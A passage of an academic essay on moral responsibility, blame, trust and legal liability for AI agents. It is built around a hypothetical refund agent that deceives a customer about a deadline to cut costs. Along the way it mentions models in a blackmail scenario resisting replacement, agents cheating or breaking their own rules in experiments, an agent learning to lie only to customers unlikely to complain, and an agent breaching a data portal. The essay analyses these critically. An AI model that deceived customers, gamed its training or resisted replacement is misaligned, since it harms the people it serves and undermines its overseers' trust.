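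Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, gives a separate argument for exempting AI systems under each of Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility. AI systems have no character to disdain, because they care about nothing and any values they stand for come from their designers. They have no judgment to criticise, because they can offer only technical explanations of what they did. They cannot show poor regard for anyone, because they cannot weigh other people's interests or take up another point of view.

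Tollon based these conclusions on the systems of 2022, and the claims about judgment and regard now have to be supported with evidence about each agent. Jaipersaud and Creager's model was less likely to cause a harm the more severe the harm was, which is at least a functional way of weighing interests. The claim about character is false if Altehenger and colleagues are right that AI systems can have intrinsic desires. Tollon could answer that only a conscious being can really care about anything or weigh anyone's interests, but the case for exemption would then depend on that premise.

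### When it makes sense to blame

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, distinguish whether an AI system is blameworthy from whether it makes sense to blame it. A system is blameworthy if it is morally responsible for its bad conduct. Blaming it makes sense if the blame does something valuable. For example, it may sometimes do good to blame a child who is not fully blameworthy. They argue that if blame keeps enough of its valuable functions when people direct it at AI systems, there is some reason to blame these systems, though other reasons may outweigh it.

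The usual objection to blaming someone who is not blameworthy is that blame hurts, so it would be unfair. Altehenger and Menges think this objection does not apply to machines if blame cannot harm them. But blame can still be inaccurate, because resentment represents its target as having shown ill will or indifference. Someone who resents a chair for hurting her knee is wrong about the chair, even though she does it no injustice.

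Retribution gives wrongdoers the harm they deserve. Altehenger and Menges deny that this is valuable. They also doubt that blame can harm an AI system, which probably feels no pain and has no desire that blame would typically frustrate. The claim about desire is less clear for language model agents. The models in Anthropic's blackmail scenario acted as if they wanted to avoid replacement, so on a functionalist theory of desire, replacing one might frustrate that desire, though a reproach in a chat would not. Even replacement probably wouldn't satisfy a retributivist, who wants the wrongdoer to suffer and not just to miss a goal.

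**Changing behaviour.** Blame can change an AI system if a human supervisor reviews complaints and alters the system, or if the system learns from the complaints itself. Altehenger and Menges add that machines would have an advantage, because a machine that has learned a lesson will not act against it through weakness of will. Current agents do not show this advantage, since many of the agents in Vaid's experiments broke a rule in their own instructions.

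On Michael McKenna's conversational view, blame is part of a moral conversation. The wrongdoer's action conveys an attitude, the victim responds by blaming him, and he then explains, justifies or apologises. Altehenger and Menges thought such an exchange implausible with the AI systems of the time, including ChatGPT, because the systems could not explain or justify their decisions. The refund agent can go through all these steps, but its explanation may not come from the states that led to the lie, since models sometimes invent reasons for text an experimenter inserted into their responses. However, people also learn from moral conversations about wrongdoers who cannot take part, such as American slaveholders. Customers and managers could discuss the agent's lie in this way even if the agent's own account of it were worthless.

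A person who protests at being wronged asserts that she deserved better. The wrongdoer doesn't have to understand the protest, so one can protest against a dictator who will never hear of it. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that puts speed above pedestrians' safety, and think that pedestrians can sensibly protest against its priorities. Protest can therefore still make sense against an AI agent, but only if the agent has objectionable priorities. If the refund agent misread the date while trying to be truthful, the customer has no such complaint against it, though she may have one against a retailer that let it work unchecked.

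Blame can serve as a signal to other people. Someone who objects to a colleague's racist joke shows everyone present which norms she accepts, and shows the victim that she is on his side. Objecting to a robot waiter that serves white customers first sends the same signals. Signalling requires an audience, so a customer who blames a language model agent in a private chat about a refund sends no signal unless she tells other people what happened.

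Altehenger and Menges add a sixth function of blame, taken from Scanlon, which is to adjust a relationship after one party has damaged it. After a ferry accident with many deaths, for example, people may suspend their trust in the ferry company. They can also suspend their trust in an AI system that abandons the priorities they could reasonably expect of it. This function depends more on the target than protest or signalling does, because it makes sense only if the target's conduct is evidence of what it will do next.

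Blame can still serve several of these functions when its target is a machine, because they hardly involve the wrongdoer. Blaming the refund agent can therefore have a point, but this doesn't settle whether the agent is any more blameworthy than the chair. Altehenger and Menges acknowledge that blaming the machine may also let a designer or company escape attention. They reply that in some cases this may be a reason to blame only the company, but in others nobody else is to blame, or the victim needs support immediately and the culprit is out of reach.

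### What blame changes when the weights stay fixed

If the customer writes "You lied to me", her words become part of the context and can affect everything the agent writes afterwards. The agent may recheck the order record and correct the date. In Vaid's experiments, a single warning from a teammate stopped many agents from cheating without any change to their weights. Those warnings came before the agents submitted their work, so they were closer to reminders than to blame.

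The tester can also check whether the reproach itself matters, or only the information in it, by having some customers reproach the agent and others neutrally point out that the date was wrong. Suppose the agent reopens 70 of 100 valid claims after a neutral correction and 90 after a reproach, but also reopens 5 of 100 expired claims after a neutral message and 25 after an undeserved reproach. The increase of 20 in both groups suggests that the agent gives in to angry customers, although the results for valid claims alone would make blame look effective.

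The effect ends with the conversation unless something carries it forward. The retailer's system could store a note that customers have complained about false deadlines, and later instances would read it. Or the developer could train the model on customers' complaints. That would change its behaviour toward every customer at once, whereas blaming one shop assistant could not change how a whole chain of shops treats its customers. But people would then decide whether to act on the complaints, and the instance that lied would take no part.

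### Blame as cultivation

Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer make the effect of blame on later conduct central to responsibility. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) group them as defenders of agency cultivation. On this view, responding to reasons is a skill that needs constant practice, like mountain biking, rather than a fixed trait like lactose intolerance. People keep practising partly because others resent them when they fail. Holding each other responsible is justified because over time it makes people better at recognising and acting on moral considerations, even if they often do not know why they acted as they did.

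This looks promising for machines, since it depends on whether an agent can improve, not on whether it had perfect control. Vallor and Vierkant discuss Dane Leigh Gogoshin's earlier argument that a machine belongs to the moral community if it can reliably behave according to moral norms. They reply that the aim is to develop agents who understand why they should behave well, and that training a machine only adjusts its tendencies. Any moral understanding in the process belongs to the designers. This would be a serious objection to counting the refund agent as responsible if the agent only avoided words that had drawn complaints. It is weaker against an agent that recognises unfamiliar hardships as reasons for honesty, although a sceptic like Véliz would still call that imitation.

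Training an agent on complaints could easily teach it the wrong lesson. Suppose a successful lie earns 1 point of reward, a complaint subtracts 5 points, and one deceived customer in ten complains. A lie then earns 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points on average, so training favours lying. If a complaint subtracts 20 points, the average falls to −1 and training favours honesty. But an agent that can tell which customers will complain earns more by lying only to the others, so training could make it sensitive to blame but not to the reasons for it.

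Sripada argues in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that the problem is more basic, because a reinforcement-learning agent learns which actions bring reward, but something else has to fix what counts as reward. If cheese earns 10 points and grapes earn nothing, an agent that knows where both are and makes no mistakes cannot choose the grapes. Likewise, an agent with a bad reward function cannot knowingly and competently do good, and learning cannot give it a better aim. Sripada concludes that such an agent is not truly responsible for the bad things it does.

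The obvious changes to a reinforcement-learning agent would not make it truly responsible. Adding randomness only makes the agent less predictable. Adding a higher-level process that chooses among reward functions does not help either, because that process needs a fixed target of its own. A designer could set the target as "do whatever morality requires", but could just as easily set it as "do whatever your selfish interests require", and an agent with the second target would not be moved by any moral principle it worked out. Sripada accepts that if humans are also reinforcement-learning agents, which remains an open question, they are not truly responsible either.

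The argument describes an ideal learner. Like Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about built-in attitudes, it fits deployed language models poorly, because they normally no longer have a reward function. Such a model may be able to choose honesty even when a lie would have scored higher. A compatibilist can also ask why an inability to do good should excuse the agent. If the reward function made it ruthless, its ruthlessness may explain its conduct as well as any human vice does. The argument is more convincing as a warning about cultivation, since complaints can teach an agent better ways of getting what it already values but may not teach it to value anything new.

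### Vulnerability

Vallor and Vierkant argue that machines also lack the mutual vulnerability that makes blame effective between people. The victim has suffered harm, and the wrongdoer can suffer shame, guilt or exclusion if she does not put things right. Software cannot suffer any of these. The people around it could, but organisations often keep them too far from the victim for her anger to reach them.

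Vallor and Vierkant compare two wrong diagnoses that leave a patient disabled. In the first, a doctor makes the error and cannot explain it, but she still has to face the patient, and his distress may make her more careful. In the second, an automated system makes the error, and the engineers and medical staff who check its overall performance have never met the patient. No one on that team clearly has to answer to him. But if a single doctor had invented, built and deployed the system, she would have to answer for the error, even if she had no idea why the system made it. Vallor and Vierkant conclude that the responsibility gap comes mainly from the missing relationship with the patient, not from missing knowledge or control.

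This account of why blame works can be true even if vulnerability is not a condition of responsibility. Blame has no effect on a dying man who cares nothing for anyone's opinion, but he can still be responsible for a cruel remark. Vallor and Vierkant might answer that he belongs to a community whose members are generally vulnerable to each other. That would explain why people blame one another, but his responsibility seems to depend on what he understood and intended.

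Another reply is to make machines vulnerable in a functional sense, by giving an agent goals that it can pursue only while people are willing to deal with it. The agent would then have something to lose, but fearing what a harmed person may do is different from caring about her. This would also be a dangerous way to close the gap, because an agent with a stake in its own standing has a motive to hide its mistakes.

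Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, denies that artificial agents threaten what people ought to care about in practices of praise and blame. Vallor and Vierkant disagree because they think people form their moral identities and build trust by calling each other to account, and that this has value even if machines could be made to behave well by other means. They describe an airline employee who can only read an automated system's decision to a stranded passenger, so the passenger is angry at a person who can do nothing about it. A retailer would create the same situation if it kept one employee to apologise for its refund agent but didn't let her reopen claims.

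### The retribution gap and whom people blame

*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) describes a further mismatch, which Danaher calls a retribution gap. As Kneer and Christen set out the argument in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), people want to hold somebody responsible and punish them even when there is a responsibility gap, so they will look for a target where there is no appropriate one. They may punish an engineer who took every precaution. They may also blame the machine while a careless company escapes, and a company could encourage them to. Over time, unsatisfied demands for punishment might weaken trust in the law.

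The argument depends on how people respond. Kneer and Christen gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story in which a military pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. Some read about a human pilot, and others about an AI system that made its own decisions. The two groups judged the bombing about equally wrong. People therefore seem willing to call a machine's action wrong, as Semler's distinction between doing wrong and being responsible allows. This result doesn't show whom they want to punish.

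Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked participants directly about blame. In their story, an agent called Jarvis uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Each of 513 participants read one of twelve versions, which varied whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether the chemical made people ill or was luckily diluted by heavy rain. Knowledge affected blame far more than the kind of agent did, with effect sizes of 0.219 and 0.038 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. Participants were also as willing to say that the robot "knew" as that it "had information".

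Oddly, when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also blamed a robot described as knowing about the pollution slightly less when it made people ill than when no one was harmed. Stuart and Kneer suggest that real harm prompts people to look for a human culprit. If so, people partly avoid the retribution gap by blaming a human instead of the machine, though they may blame the wrong person. The result also matters for cultivation, because a system that learned from such reactions would receive the mildest criticism for its worst outcomes. The effect was small and concerned an imaginary robot, so it needs testing with language model agents.

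In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) found across three studies that people who attribute a mind to an AI system are more likely to blame it, and warned that the system could become a scapegoat. A retailer that gives its AI refund agent a name and a warm manner might therefore shift some of a customer's anger from itself to the agent.

Victims may also want to understand what happened to them. Rebera (2024), in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, argues that people make sense of an injury partly by adjusting their reactive attitudes as they learn more. The customer would stop resenting a clerk if she learned that he had misread a date. With an agent, she may not know whether it had a motive at all, so she can't sustain her resentment or let it go. Rebera calls this harm to her ability to interpret what happened a hermeneutic harm, and holds that it can occur whether or not responsibility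 gaps are real. The retailer could reduce it by finding out why the agent gave a false date and telling her.

### Reliance and trust

People rely on many things that they do not trust. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives the example of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular walks to tell the time. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. Baier held that trusting someone means relying on that person's good will, which is why trust can be betrayed.

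Later accounts disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance. Richard Holton (1994), in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe*, adds the participant stance, so that trusting someone to do something means relying on her to do it and being ready to feel betrayed if she does not. Karen Jones (1996), in *Trust as an Affective Attitude*, describes trust as optimism about another's good will and competence, together with an expectation that she will be moved by the thought that one is counting on her. Katherine Hawley (2014), in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment*, appeals to commitments instead of motives. On her account, trusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet that commitment.

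These accounts would require different evidence about the refund agent.

| Attitude | What it involves | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Expecting true dates | It is almost always honest, including in unfamiliar cases |
| Trust (Baier) | Relying on its good will | It gives up savings to spare a customer, even when nobody will check |
| Trust (Holton) | Being ready to feel betrayed | It shows good will, and it is not exempt from resentment |
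| Trust (Jones) | Expecting it to respond to being counted on | "I am relying on you" makes true dates more common, but not false assurances |
| Trust (Hawley) | Believing it has a commitment and will meet it | It finds another way to give the right date when it loses the database |

Reliance can be a matter of calculation. Suppose the customer can check the deadline herself in a few minutes, which she values at 2 euros, and a false date would cost her 400 euros. If *p* is the probability that the agent gives her a false date, she does better not to check when 400*p* < 2, that is, when *p* is below 0.5 per cent. A tester would need about 600 runs without a false date to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is this low (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and the result would apply only to conversations like those in the test.

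Reasons-responsiveness helps justify relying on an agent beyond those conversations. An agent that has only learned to be honest with customers who mention rent may lie to one who mentions a neighbour's hearing aid, while an agent that recognises why honesty matters is more likely to be honest with both. But responsiveness alone is not enough to justify relying on an agent. In the invented results of the refund protocol, the agent responded to a moral reason and still deceived most of the customers who gave it one.

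Good will matters most when nobody can check what an agent does. An agent that tells the truth only because the retailer audits its conversations may be perfectly reliable while the audits last. The customer could rely on the agent and the audits, but she would have no reason to trust the agent in Baier's sense. That would require evidence that the agent stays honest when honesty no longer benefits it.

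### Trust without blame

Companies often want customers to trust an AI system without holding it responsible for anything. On Holton's account, trusting someone involves being ready to feel betrayed by them, which is a way of holding them responsible. The companies' aim is therefore incoherent if the system is exempt from blame. The customer can only rely on such a system and be disappointed when it fails her. A forgiving person can still trust her friends even if she seldom resents them, because she regards them as people who could betray her.

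Hawley's account leaves more room for trust without blame. The customer could believe that the agent has a commitment to give true dates, rely on it to do so, and stop relying on it, without resentment, when it breaks that commitment. However, Scanlon would count this as blame if she stopped because the agent had failed to live up to their relationship. Trust without any form of blame is therefore possible only if distrust can be a purely practical response. A person who stops using an inaccurate map seems to respond in this way, but a map has no commitment to break.

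Parents sometimes trust a child with money partly to make him trustworthy. This kind of trust belongs to Strawson's mixture of stances and gives the child something to live up to. It would do little for a refund agent with fixed weights and no memory of earlier customers, because being trusted could not make it more trustworthy. If the retailer kept records and the developer trained on them, trusting the agent with small refunds first could be useful, but mainly for gathering evidence.

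### What each stance recommends to the customer

Under the objective stance, the customer should treat the false date as a fault. She should save the conversation, check the deadline herself, and take the matter to the retailer. She does not need to know why the agent wrote what it did. Undark (2026) calls for an "answerability chain" that leads from an agent's action to the person who authorised it. The questions are who authorised what the agent could do, who could have prevented the harm, and who must take responsibility afterwards. If the retailer can answer them, the customer can complain to someone whom her complaint can affect.

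Under the participant stance, she should first tell the agent that its message was false, ask for an explanation and demand a correction. This may be the quickest way to get the claim reopened, and the agent's response is some evidence about what happened. If it checks the record and corrects the date at once, it may have made an honest mistake. If it repeats the false date after she has quoted the true one from her receipt, an honest mistake is harder to believe. She can learn little from an apology, because models apologise readily.

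She can do both, as people often do with the employee of a company that has let them down. But she should be slow to resent the agent, since she can't tell from one false message whether it lied or misread a date, and she can't run the tests that would tell her. The retailer has the logs and can rerun the conversation. If its tests showed that the agent had understood her loss and given it no weight, she would have some reason to think badly of the agent, and a better reason to be angry with the retailer if it kept using the agent.

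## Legal liability for what agents do

To get her money back, the customer who lost 400 euros does not have to prove that the agent wronged her. Courts decide who pays for a harm mainly by looking at the people and companies involved, so a judge can order the retailer to pay even if philosophers disagree about whether the agent is to blame. Compatibilist ideas are more useful for narrower legal questions, such as whether anybody had real control over the agent and what counts as fault when a machine generated the words.

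### Liability without a blameworthy machine

Under strict liability, the victim need only show that the defendant's action caused a harm that a court can remedy. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that the defendant's care is irrelevant, and that US courts usually apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities and to many product claims. Product liability holds the manufacturer responsible for a harm. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. Negligence requires that somebody failed to take reasonable care, but that person can be a manager who skipped a test.

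Vicarious liability fits the refund case awkwardly, because the employer normally pays for a wrong the employee committed. If a machine cannot commit a wrong, there is no liability to pass on to the retailer. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) avoids this problem by measuring the agent's conduct against the standard for a human in the same job. A retailer that would be liable for a clerk's false statement should also be liable when software makes that statement in the clerk's place.

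Negligence claims against the developer face a different obstacle. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that it may be hard to prove a developer negligent if nobody could foresee what its agent would do. On one much-debated formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent when

*P* × *L* > *B*

where *P* is the probability of harm, *L* is the size of the loss and *B* is what the precaution would cost. Suppose the agent gives a false date in 4 per cent of valid claims, each worth 400 euros. The expected loss is 16 euros per claim, so a retailer that could have checked every date automatically for 10 cents was negligent. Developers sometimes answer that agents are so useful that even large risks are small by comparison. That sets the risk against the benefit of having agents at all, when the relevant comparison is with the cost of the missing precaution.

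The choice between negligence and strict liability may matter less than it seems. According to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), English courts dislike strict liability but in some cases stretch the duty of care so far that defendants almost inevitably lose. Foreseeability matters under both rules, although strict liability does not require fault.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites an argument that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control. It also considers holding agents built for one field to a higher standard than general-purpose agents. For example, a refund agent would have to be more accurate about deadlines than a general assistant. The higher standard could lead well-resourced companies to stop making specialised agents and leave them to companies that make worse ones.

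### What current law asks about the agent

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia decided a case similar to the customer's. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded damages of 650.88 Canadian dollars. It did not consider what the chatbot understood or wanted. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply equally to a much more capable agent, since an airline is also liable for what its human staff tell customers.

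California's AB 316, a statute in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the same defence, that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or offer evidence that others were at fault. Even if the refund agent had free will in List's sense, a Californian retailer could not use that as a defence.

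The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product without proof of fault. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. This ability matters because it affects safety, not because it might make the system responsible. The directive would not help the refund customer, because it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. She would have to rely on contract or consumer law. The EU has abandoned a separate AI Liability Directive, which was meant to make claims based on fault easier, as AIhub notes.

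If an agent broke into a government's data portal, a negligence claim against its developer would depend on whether the developer had taken reasonable care to contain the agent. Whether the agent could recognise a reason not to enter might still help explain the breach.

The tribunal and the two legislatures were deciding what people and companies owe, so they did not need to settle whether an AI system responds to moral reasons, cares about anyone or has experiences.

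### Meaningful human control

Holding the retailer liable doesn't show that anyone there controlled the agent. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers an account of such control, starting from autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what this meant. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the decision but hardly controls it.

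Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control by treating the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. They turn the theory's two conditions into requirements on the whole arrangement of people and machines:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
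- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in its design or use is in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects.

The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies very well, but it was tracking the snow that appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

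One can test tracking in the refund case by changing the order record and seeing whether the agent's message changes with it, but one also has to change the retailer's reasons. If the manager wrote "keep refund costs down" because she wanted the agent to catch fraudulent claims and pay every valid one, an agent that deceives honest customers does not track her reasons. If she would have been pleased with the false dates, the agent tracks her reasons very well. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war has control of the weapon and is culpable. Meaningful human control therefore does not guarantee good conduct.

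Their definition also leaves open whose reasons matter. If the manager orders the agent to lie and it refuses because consumer law forbids it, the agent tracks the legislators' reasons rather than hers. Someone still has to judge, on moral grounds, that the legislators' reasons count for more here.

The refund case could easily fail the tracing condition. The developer's engineers may know that the model sometimes deceives customers to meet a business's targets, but assume that the business will check its messages. The manager may accept that she answers for refunds, but believe that the model only repeats what is in the database. In that case, nobody among them both understands the system and feels responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap in a military case of this kind. However, the condition requires only that someone be *in a position* to understand.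 If the developer's documentation clearly warned of the problem and the manager did not read it, she could have understood, and she has a poor excuse.

Having an employee approve messages may not help. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that involving a person does not make her effective if the system works at a speed and scale far beyond her abilities. Someone who approves 2,000 messages a day will probably not compare each date with the order record. Changing the agent's surroundings could work better, just as separate lanes can keep a self-driving car away from cyclists it cannot handle safely. For example, software could insert the deadline from the database so that the agent never writes it.

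With that change, the retailer could have control over the dates even if the agent failed every test of reasons-responsiveness. The account therefore explains when people are responsible for what a machine does, and leaves open whether the machine is responsible too. In law, it is mainly useful as a standard of care. A retailer that never made sure anyone met the tracing condition cannot reasonably plead that the agent was out of its control, because losing control was part of what the retailer did wrong.

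### Putting a number on blame

When several parties contribute to a harm, it would be useful to measure how much each is to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a measure based on how much difference someone could have expected to make. Suppose an agent does *a* and a bad outcome φ follows. For any alternative *a*′, let

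δ = max(0, Pr(φ if *a*) − Pr(φ if *a*′))

Avoiding harm can be costly, and people don't usually blame Bob for failing to give up his life to save Tom. If *c* is the cost of an action, and *N* is a number larger than any of the costs, the degree of blameworthiness relative to *a*′ is

δ × [*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)] / *N*

The overall degree is the highest value for any alternative. A larger *N* gives cost less weight.

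The probabilities and costs in this table are invented. The outcome is that this customer loses the money she is owed. The retailer's risk is higher than the developer's because the retailer knows its own instruction on costs, while the developer has to average over many businesses.

| Party | What it could have done instead | Risk as it acted | Risk with the alternative | Extra cost, as a share of *N* | Degree |
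|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the model under cost targets and retrain it | 4% | 1% | 20% | 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024 |
| Retailer | Check every date automatically | 10% | 1% | 10% | 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Agent | Write the true date | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 |

If a court divided the 400 euros in these proportions, the developer would owe about 10 euros, the retailer about 32, and the agent, which owns nothing, about 358. The agent's share is so high because the agent acted last, when the outcome depended almost entirely on one message.

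The ranking reverses if the harm is described as more than 200 out of 10,000 customers with valid claims losing their money. If the errors are independent, the developer's choice raises the expected number of losses from 100 (1 per cent) to 400 (4 per cent), so the probability of this harm rises from almost 0 to almost 1. The developer's degree of blameworthiness is then about 0.8, and the retailer's is about 0.9. The agent's is close to 0, because its message to one customer makes almost no difference to the total. A court that hears one customer's claim and a regulator that looks at a year of claims could therefore use the same formula and blame different parties.

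The result also depends on whose probabilities one uses. If the agent misread the order record and believed that the deadline had passed, then by its own probabilities the customer had no claim to lose, and its degree is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner sometimes use probabilities other than the agent's own. They hold that a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug warning should be judged by the probabilities he would have had after reading it. By that standard the refund agent's degree is still 0.90, because the correct date was in its context. But the doctor could have read the warning, and the formula does not describe the capacities that determine whether the agent could have read the date correctly.

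Another difficulty is that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure cost by the agent's own utilities and let whoever builds the model decide which features of an action count as costs. If lost savings count, honesty is more costly for an agent that cares more about money. An agent for which the extra cost was 60 per cent of *N* would have a degree of blameworthiness of only 0.36. Greed would then reduce blame, whereas in theories based on quality of will it is a reason for blame. Such costs have to be excluded to avoid this result, but nothing in the formula justifies excluding them.

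Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, sets out separate conditions for causation and knowledge. Roughly, an action causes an outcome if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for that outcome, possibly through a chain of steps, and if some alternative action would not have led to the outcome by the same route. The agent meets the knowledge condition if it believes that another action was available for which one of these is true:

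- The outcome would have been less likely.
- The outcome would have been equally likely, but the agent would have been less likely to cause it.

The second clause matters in cases like Frankfurt's. Suppose the refund agent knows that a filter will replace any true date with a false one. The customer will lose her money whatever the agent writes, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives it a degree of 1 − 1 = 0. If the agent lies anyway, Beckers counts it as responsible, because it could have let the filter cause the loss. Fischer and Ravizza reached the same verdict about a person who chooses to cause something she knows will happen anyway.

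Beckers also defines the degree of responsibility as the increase in the probability of the outcome plus α times any increase in the probability of causing it. With the filter in place, the agent's degree would be 0 + α × 1 = α. Beckers does not fix the value of α, so the formula does not determine how this lie compares with an ordinary one.

Both measures leave out most of what compatibilists disagree about. Beckers assumes that an AI system controls any action that results from the correct operation of its program, and by that standard a thermostat would have control too. Fischer and Ravizza would ask whether the mechanism that produces the action responds to reasons and is the agent's own. Beckers also distinguishes responsibility from blame, which further depends on how bad the outcome was and what the agent would have had to give up to avoid it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention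 separately from blameworthiness, so an agent that merely accepted the customer's loss can be as blameworthy as one that wanted her to suffer.

The formula also divides blame poorly within a group. Suppose an automatic date check would certainly have prevented a loss, but works only if the developer builds it and the retailer switches it on. If each reasonably believes there is a 95 per cent chance the other will do nothing, each could have reduced the risk by only 5 percentage points alone, although together they could have removed it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the same problem among fishermen who jointly exhaust a fishery. They suggest also assessing the group as a single agent, but have not worked out how to divide its blame among the members.

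### Fault standards for agents

Some legal rules require a particular state of mind, such as knowledge or intent. Civil courts mostly judge conduct by an objective standard, but criminal courts usually ask what the defendant actually knew or wanted. If AI agents have no intentions, companies might escape rules that require a state of mind by having agents do what the law forbids their employees to do.

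Ayres and Balkin propose two ways to prevent this. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires a human defendant to have a particular state of mind, courts could instead ask whether the people who designed and used the program behaved reasonably. They point out that the law excuses people who lacked a guilty mind partly to protect their liberty, since someone who fears punishment for an innocent mistake may keep quiet about things worth saying. A program has no such liberty to protect. This argument does not depend on their premise that AI programs lack intentions. Even if the refund agent intended to deceive the customer, a strict standard would not take away any freedom that matters to it, though that could change if future agents have interests of their own.

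This legal sense of intention is wider than Ward and colleagues' definition. Under a rule that Ayres and Balkin cite, courts treat people who know that a result is substantially certain as if they had desired it. If the refund agent knew that its message would almost certainly cost the customer 400 euros, it legally intended her loss, even though the loss was only a side effect of saving money. The rule is sensible for deciding who should pay her, but it would be a bad way to judge whether the agent was malicious or indifferent.

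*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), argues that legislators should impose legal duties directly on AI agents. They call an entity a "legal actor" if it can take actions of its own and has legal duties, and they argue that it can have duties without having rights. An ordinary knife is not to blame for a stabbing, but it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could tell that someone was about to use it for murder. They would enforce these duties mainly by requiring developers and users to ensure that their agents are designed to obey the law.

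O'Keefe and colleagues think an entity can have legal duties if it can reason about them and change its behaviour to comply. These abilities are close to Fischer and Ravizza's receptivity and reactivity, but they need only involve legal reasons. An agent that tells the truth only because a statute requires it could be a good legal actor, but if it recognised no moral reasons at all, it would not be responsible on Fischer and Ravizza's theory.

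O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence for an agent's state of mind, including its instructions, its written reasoning and its internal activity. They also consider a simple rule that an agent "knows" any information in its input. Courts do something similar when they assume that a company knows what is in its own records. Under this rule, the refund agent knew that the deadline had not passed, even if it had misread the date. The rule would make it easier to decide who pays, but it would treat an honest mistake as a lie. If a penalty depends on deception, a court would do better to ask whether the date was available for the agent to use in its reasoning and actions.

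Legislators could also create offences for agents that require no particular state of mind. One existing American offence is making a false or misleading written statement for the purpose of obtaining property. The refund agent's message fits this description, though lawyers might argue about whether keeping 400 euros counts as obtaining it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could commit a version of such an offence if a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities would have expected the harm. This standard could reward a retailer for using a less capable agent, because less would be expected of it. Ayres and Balkin's comparison with a human employee avoids that problem.

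Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without making the system a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, treat an AI system's agency as a legal fiction that helps courts trace culpability to people.

### Insured responsibility

List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems might themselves be responsible, as companies can be. His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry whose sinking in 1987 killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but no individual was found legally responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. Holding the company itself responsible might have filled that gap. List thinks the same gap can arise when an AI system does serious harm even though everyone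 who designed, owned, ran and regulated it was careful.

He therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone has agreed to take over their liability. An insurer could take on that liability. The retailer might have to insure its agent before letting it refuse claims, and the insurer would pay customers whom the agent deceived. Insurers would also have a reason to test agents for honesty, because they could charge more to cover agents that lie when pressed to save money.

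*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects to both parts of the proposal. It argues that requiring moral agency is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking an AI system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to take over liability can fill a responsibility gap only if there is an independent reason to hold its signatories responsible. This second objection is persuasive about blame, since paying the customer does not make an insurer guilty of deceiving her. It is less of a problem for compensation, which is what she mainly needs and which an insurer can provide without being at fault.

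### Would a responsible machine shield its makers?

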